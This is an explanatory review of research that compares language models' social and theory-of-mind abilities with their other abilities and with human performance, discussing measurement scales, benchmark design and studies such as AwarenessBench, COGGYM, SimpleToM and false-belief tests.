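Comparing gains in percentage points assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which is rarely true. Suppose that in one year a model family goes from 90% to 95% on a social test and from 40% to 60% in mathematics. In percentage points, mathematics improved four times as much. But the social error rate halved, while the mathematics error rate fell by a third. Another common measure, which stretches out the ends of the scale, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On that measure the gains are almost the same, at 0.75 for the social test and 0.81 for mathematics. So whether mathematics, social skill or neither appears to have improved more can depend on the measure. A skill can also improve fastest because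 it started furthest behind, or because developers worked hardest on it.

The remaining option is to set the model against professionals doing a real task, such as settling disputes between neighbours or preparing tax returns:

win rate = (wins + half of the ties) / all comparisons

Comparing models with professionals on real work captures things that a written test can't, such as whether people in a dispute reach a settlement. But it assumes that the professionals are equally expert in their fields, which is hard to arrange. Beating a typical telephone fundraiser is not comparable to beating a research mathematician. Real work also mixes abilities. A model might outperform a mediator because it has read every document in the case, even if it understands the people in the dispute no better. This kind of evidence is still necessary. Burnell and colleagues write that tests of separate mental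 abilities can't replace tests on the work a system will do, and that researchers have yet to establish how the two relate.

### DeepMind's protocol

The most developed proposal for measuring how AI systems compare with people comes from the same Google DeepMind paper and covers all ten faculties in its taxonomy. In the first of three stages, testers give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The makers of the tasks should keep them private so that no model can have trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answer.

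In the second stage, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The last stage produces a profile showing the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues would accept a simple average of the tasks within a faculty, but they suggest that item-response theory might work better. Its statistical models estimate each question's difficulty together with each test-taker's ability, so scores depend less on which questions are on the test.

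This would answer most of the objections to raw scores, but a percentile can't exceed 100. If a system outperforms everyone in the sample at both algebra and reading people's intentions, the profile can't show which is its greater strength. The profiles in the paper are also hypothetical, because the tests needed to produce real ones don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues report "large coverage gaps" in metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

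A survey of research papers suggests that social skills are studied much less than reasoning. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted 15,934 papers on language models from four AI conferences into 14 domains of ability. Reasoning was a direct subject of 3,388 papers, while only 62 dealt directly with both theory of mind and social interaction. Those 62 are about 31 times as many as one would expect if the two topics appeared independently, which implies that at least one of the topics was a direct subject of fewer than about 180 papers, roughly 1% of the total.

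To help fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 contest in March 2026 on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Entrants had a month to design tests in five areas, including social cognition, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June. No results from the social cognition track seem to have been published.

zxsimon's blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes a winning entry that zxsimon co-wrote for another track. The entry tested planning and flexibility with simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. Five people tested the games and found them trivial. That is reasonable evidence that the games are easy for people, but five testers are too few to estimate a model's percentile. A model at the 84th percentile would beat all five of a randomly chosen group about 42% of the time (0.84 to the fifth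 power), so doing so wouldn't distinguish it from a model at the 99th. zxsimon also doubts that scores on such games predict how well models do real work.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that small samples have often made human baselines in machine learning noisy. It requires developers to report how many people took part and their qualifications, and gives full credit only if they also describe how they recruited them. This information is at least as important for social tests, because what counts as tactful or rude varies between countries and generations. Reports should also say how careless participants were handled, since excluding them changed the outcome of the comparison with GPT-3 in Trott and colleagues' false-belief study.

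### Who decides the right answer?

The correct answer to a sum stays the same even if most people get it wrong. A question about how Maria feels after her friend cancels dinner usually has no such independent answer, especially if Maria is fictional, so test makers often count whatever most people, or a panel of experts, chose as correct.

Consensus scoring, which marks the most popular answer as correct, can favour language models for reasons that have little to do with insight. If 80% of people choose the most popular answer to each question, the average person scores 80%. Anyone who always picks the popular answer scores 100%, without being more perceptive than the people whose answers set the key. Language models are well placed to do this because pretraining teaches them to predict what people typically write. A person who notices something about a character that the majority missed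 loses a mark. Such a test can overstate how well a model understands individuals, and it can't detect understanding that is better than the crowd's.

Games avoid the problem because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle were adding poker and Werewolf to a public platform where AI models compete. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the werewolf side and lie about it while the others try to identify them. But winning takes memory and deduction as well as social skill, and it depends on who else is playing. It also depends on a model's willingness to lie, not just its ability, so a model whose training discourages lying might do badly as a werewolf even if it could deceive people very well.

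Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, affects every subject. It skews a comparison between two subjects only if it is worse in one than the other, and social tests are probably harder to protect. A test writer can make a new arithmetic problem by changing the numbers and recalculating the answer, but a new story about hurt feelings needs a new panel of people to agree on the correct answer, which makes it tempting to reuse old stories.

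Ceiling effects are also widespread. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) designed Humanity's Last Exam to avoid them, and introduced it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Social tests are especially prone to the problem because psychologists wrote many of them for young children or to identify people with social difficulties, and most healthy adults find them easy.

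Making a test harder can introduce a different bias if its writers choose questions based on how models do on them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. That makes sense for a test of reliability, but if researchers filtered only the mathematics questions this way and not the social ones, social skill would look stronger than it is.

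### Choosing the comparison skills

Even with perfect tests, the verdict can depend on the choice of other abilities to compare. For example, if a model ranked at the 84th percentile in social cognition, that would be weak compared with its mathematics (99th percentile), coding (98th) and law (95th), but strong compared with its ability to count objects in pictures (20th) and learn unfamiliar video games (5th).

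Real models have weaknesses of this kind. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. ARC Prize (2026), which runs AI competitions, reported in the middle of the year that the puzzles in its ARC-AGI-3 test were easy for people and still hard for AI. The puzzles resemble video games in which players have to work out the goal for themselves. Someone who wanted to make language models look socially gifted could compare their social skill with these weaknesses, and a sceptic could compare it with their skill at competition mathematics.

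Testing every faculty, as DeepMind proposes, makes this sort of selection harder, but the answer still depends on how finely researchers divide the abilities. Splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and probability would count it three times instead of once. Researchers can at least settle the list before they see the scores. They should also compare tests in the same format, because comparing a written social test with a visual puzzle mostly shows that the model handles text better than images.

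The closest match comes from asking different questions about the same story, such as where the chocolate is now and where Anna thinks it is. Both questions require the same reading and much of the same memory, so a difference in scores is easier to attribute to reasoning about beliefs. On an ordinary benchmark, as Fang and colleagues point out, a wrong answer could equally come from poor reasoning, memory or attention. The belief question is harder for people too, so the comparison still needs a human baseline. If people score 10 points lower on belief questions than on factual ones and a model scores only 5 points lower, the model is relatively strong at tracking beliefs, provided that neither has reached the maximum score. That would be good evidence about one part of theory of mind, but little evidence about tact, negotiation or reading a face.

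## What do tests of many abilities at once show?

Several research groups have measured social and non-social abilities in the same language models. In most of their results, models did better at written social reasoning than at planning or reasoning about physical objects. None of the results show models doing better at social reasoning than at mathematics, and none compare models with the same group of people on both. They therefore don't settle whether the contrast that first made people suspect a social advantage is real.

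### How do models compare with people who took the same test?

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. Because the full benchmark has 14,381 items, the people answered a sample of 153 questions, which took up to five hours. The benchmark covers four kinds of awareness, by which Li and colleagues mean the ability to represent and use information about something. The four kinds are awareness of other people (social awareness), of one's own thinking (metacognition), of oneself (self-awareness) and of one's surroundings (situational awareness).

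Relative to people, the models did best on the social questions, as we would expect if they were disproportionately good at social reasoning. The median model beat the best of the three human groups by 26.9% on social awareness and by 8.7% on situational awareness. Even the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and by 50.6% on self-awareness.

Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the 27% lead. Li and colleagues also report that the median model beat people on only one of the separate abilities they tested, a non-social one, which was judging whether a piece of text came from a model's training, its testing or its everyday use. A model that trails the same people on all four social abilities can't lead them on the average of the four. The researchers may have taken a separate median for each ability, so the median model could differ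 each time, but this seems unlikely to produce a lead that large.

The human scores on the social questions are also surprisingly low. There were only 40 of these questions, ten for each of four abilities:

- working out what characters believe, want or intend
- understanding what someone implies but doesn't say
- judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a named country
- drawing conclusions about everyday social situations

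The models' median score on the 40 questions was 60%, so a lead of 26.9% means the best human group averaged about 47%, or 33% if the lead is in percentage points. Guessing would give about 29%. People normally do much better on this kind of material. For instance, they score above 85% on SocialIQa, the source of the questions about everyday situations.

One likely reason is that Li and colleagues removed every social question that three baseline models all answered correctly. They did this to avoid a ceiling effect, but questions that every model gets right often have a clear answer. In one sample question, Kendall's shirt was torn off while Kendall was crowd surfing at a concert, and the task is to choose how you would describe Kendall. The options are someone who likes to party, embarrassed, and regretful about losing the shirt. All three seem defensible, even though the researchers also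 tried to remove ambiguous questions.

The questions about customs cover 75 countries. A model that has read about all of them has an advantage over any one person, but that advantage comes more from knowing facts about places than from understanding people.

The evidence for a human lead in the other two domains is no stronger. People didn't take two of the four self-awareness tests, because the researchers thought those tests made sense only for models. On a third, recognising one's own writing, the three people in a pilot study all scored 100%, so the researchers credited every human group with 100%. In the last test, people say whether they know how to solve very hard academic questions, and they are marked right if their self-assessment matches how they did. This scoring favours people who know little. Someone who knows no graduate-level chemistry will guess wrong on about 75% of four-option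 questions, so they can be marked right 75% of the time by always saying they don't know the answer. A model that can answer half of the questions has a harder task, because it has to tell which ones it can answer.

One of the three metacognition tests is a questionnaire on which people and models rate how well they understand and manage their own minds. Higher ratings earn higher scores, so modest test-takers score lower.

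Situational awareness, which includes causal reasoning and planning, is the most useful remaining comparison. The models' lead over people was about three times as large on the social questions as on the situational ones. But the researchers again credited people with 100% on one situational ability, recognising misuse, which makes the models' situational lead look smaller. The samples are also small, so a model that scores 60% on 40 questions has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so we also can't tell from it how current systems compare.

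### Do models judge situations the way people do?

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of tasks. It tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments from 100 published cognitive science papers. The experiments cover theory of mind, moral judgment, language, causal reasoning and physical reasoning, among other topics. Some use only text, while others use images or video.

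The researchers measured how closely models' answers match people's, not whether they are correct. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame each of several people deserves for a bad outcome. For each experiment, they calculated the correlation between the model's average answers and people's average answers, then squared it to get R². A value of 1 means the model's answers rise and fall exactly in step with people's, and 0 means the two are unrelated. A model that rated every culprit ten points more blameworthy than people did would still score 1.

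People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so Wu and colleagues measured agreement between people as a reference. They split the participants in each experiment into random halves and correlated the two halves' averages. Half a group gives noisier averages than the whole group, so they adjusted each correlation r upwards with a standard formula, 2r / (1 + r), before squaring it.

On text, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.93 for people and 0.07 for random answers. It did about as well on images (0.58, compared with 0.95 for people) but worse on video (0.43, compared with 0.92 for people).

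Two of the experiments show why a low score is hard to interpret. In the first, pirates land on an island, walk close by a map without picking it up, and go straight to where they dig. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, rating this 82 out of 100 on average. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36, so both missed a fairly simple inference about what someone knows. In the second, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51. People gave that exact price a probability of only about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave $51 a probability of 100% every time. Its answer differs from people's, but taking Fred at his word is hardly a failure of social understanding.

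Wu and colleagues argue that the differences between models and people don't arise because models are better at the tasks. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had accuracy figures, and on those people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%. The model also tended to resemble people more in the experiments where it was more accurate. This makes the model's mistakes a more likely explanation for the differences than superior judgment, though 11 experiments are weak evidence about all 258.

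The paper reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people was lowest on physical reasoning, at 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video, and higher on theory of mind, moral judgment, causal reasoning and language. One would expect this pattern if models learn more about people than about colliding objects from human writing.

However, the physical experiments often show complex, continuous scenes, while experiments on other topics more often use still pictures or simple grids. The model's errors on the physical scenes may therefore come from poor perception rather than poor reasoning. Results also varied widely within each topic, from near-perfect agreement in some experiments to almost none in others.

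### Where does social ability rank among a model's other abilities?

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) ranked abilities without testing people. They combined 19,535 questions from 22 existing tests to help employers decide which work to give to AI. About a third of the questions came from tests of theory of mind, emotion or social norms.

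Two language models first rated how much each question demands of each capability, on a scale from 0 to 5. A statistical model then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate how high the demand can go before the system starts to fail. For each capability that a question needs, it calculates:

margin = system's capability − question's demand

The larger the margins, the more likely the system is to answer correctly. When a question needs several capabilities, the smallest margin counts most.

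The researchers applied this to six systems from Google and OpenAI, with these average results:

| Capability | Accuracy on questions that need it | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
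| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Social cognition ranks second of the eight abilities, well above planning and reasoning about objects. It is effectively level with language, since the two differ by only 0.06 and each estimate is typically uncertain by about 0.4.

The ranking depends heavily on the rating scales, though. Prunty and colleagues defined the levels separately for each capability, and they don't assume that a level-4 demand on memory is as hard as a level-4 demand on theory of mind. If the raters had placed every social question one level lower, the estimate for social cognition would fall by about one level, and social cognition would drop from second place to fifth. The battery also contains few hard social questions. Of the questions that need social cognition, 92% are at level 1 or 2 and none is at level 5.

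The battery includes 210 items from EWoK, a 2024 benchmark by Ivanova and colleagues that tests social knowledge alongside physical and spatial knowledge. These items could have given a closer comparison, but the profiles pool them with all the others and so don't show how the systems did on each kind of knowledge.

The OECD's experts rated the best AI systems of November 2024 in nine domains, on scales where level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Its experts gave language a 3, but social interaction and problem solving each got a 2.

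The social rating is low largely because of what the scale includes. The experts credited GPT-4o and similar models with strong social memory, but marked them down for having no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO also got a 2, because it has a body and basic perception but is much worse than these models at solving problems. The description of level 3 on the language scale mentions advanced social reasoning, so some of what a chatbot does when it advises someone about a quarrel counts towards its language rating.

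A difference of one level also means little, because the OECD built each scale with the steps AI had already achieved at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top, and all nine ratings were 2 or 3. In a later paper, the OECD (2026) used the same indicators to compare AI's abilities with the demands of different occupations. It found AI furthest from meeting the demands of jobs that require interpersonal understanding, contextual judgment, complex decisions and responsibility. Because this comparison relies on the same indicators, it isn't independent evidence that AI is socially weak.

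*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI on ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and vision, but doesn't treat social ability as a separate category. Each ability is worth ten points. The score measures progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It is based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on ability tests.

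Theory of mind is worth two points out of 100, as part of reasoning, so a system could score 98% without any marks for it. One sample question is whether Mary, who picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket, is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. Recognising emotions in faces counts towards vision, and understanding other people's feelings counts towards common sense.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, got full marks for both theory of mind and mathematics. It got no marks for storing long-term memories, which is also necessary for keeping up a relationship.

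### Are other abilities improving faster?

Wu and colleagues found that models' agreement with people improved much more slowly than their scores on tests of science, mathematics and coding, which came close to the maximum over the same two years. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an R² of 0.52 on text, and the much newer GPT-5.2 reached 0.51. On images, the R² rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Among models with openly available weights, larger ones agreed more with people, but once the researchers accounted for size, newer models were no better on text.

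The researchers attribute the difference to training on checkable answers, which suits mathematics and coding better than questions such as how much blame a careless driver deserves. Such questions may also be rarer in the training material. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it because the researchers didn't vary how the models were trained.

The comparison is also limited as evidence about social ability. The experiments include physical and causal reasoning, so the slow improvement isn't specific to social tasks. R² and the percentage of correct answers are different measures, and a model can become more accurate without becoming more like people, as the laptop example suggests.

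Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-4 in 2023 with GPT-5 in 2025 by giving marks for correct performance. Theory of mind rose from zero to two points out of two, while mathematics rose from four to ten out of ten. Theory of mind gained a larger share of its available points, but a two-point scale is too coarse to show which improved faster. GPT-4's zero also seems harsh, since it beat children aged seven to ten in the tests by van Duijn and colleagues, though Hendrycks and colleagues use an educated adult as their standard.

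The workplace profiles suggest that the strongest systems outperform others in areas where models are usually weak. Prunty and colleagues estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning ability at 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next-best system, but systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language. If planning keeps catching up, social cognition will stand out less, even if it doesn't get worse.

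| Battery | Comparison skill | Direction of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Metacognition, self-awareness, situational awareness | Social ability stronger relative to people, but the paper's figures conflict |
| Wu and colleagues, by topic | Physical reasoning | Theory of mind and moral judgment closer to human answers, in one model |
| Wu and colleagues, over time | Science, mathematics, coding | Slower improvement on social and other everyday reasoning combined |
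| Prunty and colleagues | Knowledge, language, planning, objects | Social ability below knowledge, level with language, above planning and objects |
| OECD | Language, problem solving | Social ability below language, level with problem solving |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mathematics | Full marks for GPT-5 on both |

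## Do high scores on theory-of-mind and emotion tests show social understanding?

Language models match or beat most people on many written tests of theory of mind and emotion. They can usually work out what someone believes or feels when asked directly. They are less reliable at using that knowledge to answer other questions, such as what the person will do next. Few of these tests include non-social questions of similar difficulty, so high scores on them are weak evidence that models are better at social reasoning than at other skills.

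### One item and its controls

Stories like the one about Anna's chocolate date from the early 1980s, when the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told one to children. As Kouwenhoven and colleagues recount, none of the children aged three to four answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

Another version uses a misleading container. A bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, so when she reads the label she will believe it contains chocolate.

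A model could give that answer without considering Sam at all, for example by always naming the food that isn't in the bag. To rule this out, researchers add control scenarios that keep most of the wording but give Sam a true belief. For the popcorn bag, they could look like this:

| Scenario | In the bag | Label | How Sam learns about it | Sam believes it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Popcorn | Chocolate | Reads the label | Chocolate |
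| Open bag | Popcorn | Chocolate | Looks inside | Popcorn |
| Informed | Popcorn | Chocolate | A friend tells her the truth | Popcorn |
| Correct label | Popcorn | Popcorn | Reads the label | Popcorn |

Swapping the two foods throughout gives four more scenarios, which catch a model that simply prefers one of the words.

### Small changes that broke GPT-3.5

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that the best language models did about as well as nine-year-olds on false-belief tests. He argued that we must either accept that models have theory of mind or doubt the tests that psychologists use on children.

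Ullman (2023) replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He took stories that GPT-3.5 had got right and changed details that ought to change the answer. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still put a 95% probability on Sam believing it was full of chocolate. The probability was 98% when the story said that Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 put a 99% probability on Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, though Mark had moved it himself. On one question about the transparent bag, an accidental double space changed the model's answer from popcorn to chocolate.

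Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. This is a good argument, and his example shows that it applies to mathematics as much as to social reasoning.

But people make some of the same mistakes. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 757 people given similar alterations also failed on half of them. If failing an alteration proves that a model lacks theory of mind, it would seem to prove the same about people.

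Some of the errors may also have little to do with reasoning about minds. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) found that models often fail the transparent-bag story because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that many errors on Ullman's stories disappear when researchers spell out implications of this kind. The altered stories therefore partly test knowledge of transparent containers, and they may understate a model's social reasoning. This explanation doesn't apply to the story of Mark and the cat, which has no physical implications to spell out. The OLMo 2 model that Rivière and colleagues studied made a similar mistake.

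Kosinski later published a stricter study of 40 new tasks, each with one false-belief scenario, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four. A model passed a task only if it got all eight scenarios right. Two GPT-3.5-generation models passed 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 passed 75%. If GPT-4's errors were independent, it would have answered about 96.5% of individual scenarios correctly (0.965 to the eighth power is 0.75). Kosinski compared the 75% with the performance of six-year-olds in past studies, but those children took different tests, so the match is only approximate.

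### Do models see false beliefs everywhere?

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, replied to Kosinski that simpler explanations should be considered first. Because scores had jumped suddenly, they suspected that developers had trained newer models to solve such tasks. If so, they predicted, the models would attribute false beliefs to characters who know the truth whenever a story resembles those tasks.

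Kouwenhoven and colleagues found much the same pattern when they tested 17 open-weight models on the balanced set of stories about Sean and his book. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move but worse when the character had seen it. The problem with the word "thinks" persisted in the largest OLMo 2 model (32 billion parameters), which scored 98% on passages with that word when the character had missed the move and 35% when the character had seen it.

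However, these results don't support Pang and colleagues' explanation. The OLMo 2 models already showed the pattern at the end of pretraining, and the researchers checked that the test stories were not in the training data. Models can evidently learn this pattern from ordinary text, without training on false-belief tests.

In this study, models trained to reason step by step depended even more on the wording than other models did. But the researchers measured the probability of the next word, so the models had no chance to reason before answering and may do better in normal use.

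These models are also fairly small. Nobody seems to have published a test of Ullman's alterations on the strongest models of 2026, so we don't know whether the problem persists in the systems people use most. It's also unclear whether the problem is specific to social reasoning. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite research showing that surface changes disrupt models' reasoning in general, and a model trained on many copies of a logic puzzle may well give the usual answer to an altered version.

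A model that passes a false-belief test might still lack related social abilities. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that people's false-belief scores correlate with real social abilities such as spotting lies and understanding non-literal language, though Rivière and colleagues cite critics who think these links are weak. Even if the links are strong in people, in whom these abilities develop together, they might not hold in models, so each ability needs its own test.

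Ullman also argues that a test can be valid for children but not for machines, because we judge minds partly by how they produce their behaviour. For example, we don't feel greeted when a recorded message tells us to have a nice day. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces part of the dispute to this point, since some researchers only want models to give the answers people give, while others also want them to reach those answers in the same way. This disagreement matters less for comparing skills than for deciding whether models "really" have theory of mind, because one could equally ask whether a model that proves theorems "really" understands mathematics.

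### Why did GPT-4 miss a faux pas?

Strachan and colleagues gave five kinds of test to 250 people and three language models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints (such as "It's a bit hot in here" from someone who wants the window open) and explaining stories about things like misdirection. The people and all three models were close to perfect on the standard false-belief stories. The researchers also wrote new items for the published tests, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

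GPT-4 did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the test counts only "no" as correct. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but on the key question it typically answered that the story didn't give enough information to tell.

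The researchers then asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every story right. Its earlier low score apparently came from not committing to an inference it had made. Strachan and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages models from making unsupported claims.

LLaMA2 beat people on the original faux pas test, where the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. To check for a bias toward that answer, the researchers wrote new stories in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence, as people's did. LLaMA2 didn't distinguish the stories that suggested knowledge from the neutral ones, so its high score on the original test had come largely from assuming ignorance.

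GPT-4 was still more cautious than people, answering that it was unsure 47% of the time on the neutral stories, compared with 9% for people. Such caution could lower a model's score in any subject, but it probably has a larger effect on social tests because social questions, unlike most mathematics problems, often require a guess about something nobody has stated.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

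False-belief stories are easy for adults, so Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, made the test harder by nesting mental states. "I think you believe that she knows" is a third-order statement because it contains three of them, and the new test went up to the sixth order. The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with true-or-false statements about what the characters thought and about what had happened. They compared five models with 29,259 people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. These are the percentages correct for the two best models and for people:

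| Type of statement | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second order | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Third order | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| Fourth order | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| Fifth order | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| Sixth order | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All mental-state statements | 88.6 | 84.3 | 90.4 |
| All factual statements | 94.3 | 93.6 | 97.5 |

The paper says that GPT-4 exceeded adults at sixth-order theory of mind, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-4 gave 52 correct answers out of 56 and people gave 46, which was not a significant difference in the researchers' own test. The 56 answers came from just 14 statements, each presented in four ways. People did significantly better than GPT-4 at the fifth order, by 55 to 46.

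The researchers also scored only the answer that most participants gave to each statement, so the human figures are not the scores of a typical person. A majority is usually more accurate than its average member, which makes GPT-4's near tie overall more impressive than it looks. But on statements that most people get wrong, this method understates how accurate people are.

On the same stories, people scored 7.1 percentage points lower on statements about mental states than on factual statements, GPT-4 scored 5.7 points lower and Flan-PaLM 9.3 points lower. The difference between GPT-4's drop and people's is about four answers out of 280, so the two drops were roughly the same size. If GPT-4 had a special talent for reasoning about minds, we would expect its drop to be clearly smaller.

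### Using a belief without being asked about it

The questions in all these tests draw attention to what somebody thinks, which rarely happens in ordinary life. In the 2026 journal version of their study, Street and colleagues point out that autistic people often pass structured theory-of-mind tests but have trouble applying the same reasoning spontaneously, and that high scores on the study's own test may not carry over to more natural settings.

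*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this difference with 1,147 two-sentence stories, including the one about Mary and the mouldy Pringles. The questions for that story are whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, after the model is told that she paid, whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 50% right.

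| Percentage correct | What does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The models nearly always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, but many of their other answers treated her as if she did. GPT-4o's score of 15% is far below what guessing would get, so it was consistently applying the wrong standard. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 predicted behaviour exactly as well as Claude 3 Opus, which dates from early 2024, and much less well than o1-preview.

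Hendrycks and colleagues also used the question about Mary's knowledge as their sample item for theory of mind, on which they gave GPT-5 full marks. A test that asked what Mary would do, or whether she acted reasonably, might have given the same model a very different score.

Models score higher when reminded of their own answer about what the character knows, so part of the problem is that they fail to apply that answer. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour questions and from 25% to 84% on judgment questions. GPT-4o also improved, but only to 42% on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference.

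Asking the models to think step by step helped somewhat, but even when they reasoned at length, they could leave out the crucial fact. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

Some of the very low judgment scores might be due to ambiguity in "Was that reasonable?", since buying mouldy food is a bad outcome whatever Mary knew. That ambiguity can't explain the errors about what characters will do next, and Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models do.

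The larger problem is that the study has no matching non-social questions. Models may also give a correct fact about an object and then fail to apply it. For example, a model might correctly answer that a bridge can carry three tonnes and then send a five-tonne lorry across it. Without questions that test this, we can't tell whether the gap is a weakness in social reasoning or a general weakness in applying facts.

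### Tests of emotion and social judgment

Models have done very well on standard tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one item, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting the credit for it. The best answer is for Michael to talk to his superior, rather than argue with the colleague, resent it in silence or steal an idea back. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

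The human figure comes from the studies that introduced the tests, so the models and the people did not take them under the same conditions. The tests had also been public for years, so models might have seen the items. GPT-4 wrote new items for each test, and people found them about as hard as the old ones. This partly addresses the concern, because memorising the old items would hardly be enough to write new ones of similar difficulty.

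Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*. They compared five chatbots with 276 people on a test of choosing how to act in awkward situations. Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and you.com's assistant were significantly better than people at picking the responses that experts favoured.

The more recent *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of skills, using 137 items set in everyday Chinese situations. For each item, the test-taker ranks three possible responses from best to worst and gets credit only for matching the experts' ranking exactly, so guessing would score about 17%. Five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75.1%, compared with 70.4% for fourteen educated Chinese adults.

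The paper describes this lead as highly significant, but the calculation counts three runs of each of the five models as 15 separate models. The researchers had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the extra runs add little information. Claude Opus 4.7, the lowest-scoring model, was less than a point ahead of people.

The models' advantage also varied by skill. They outscored people on social responsibility (90% to 73%) but scored lower on communication (43% to 52%). One communication item included a 180-degree bow as an option for how to behave at a first meeting. Most people (71%) ranked it as the worst option, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always ranked it second, and GPT-5.5 explained it as a sign of politeness. This may reflect poor judgment about manners, or a failure to take into account that people can't bend that far.

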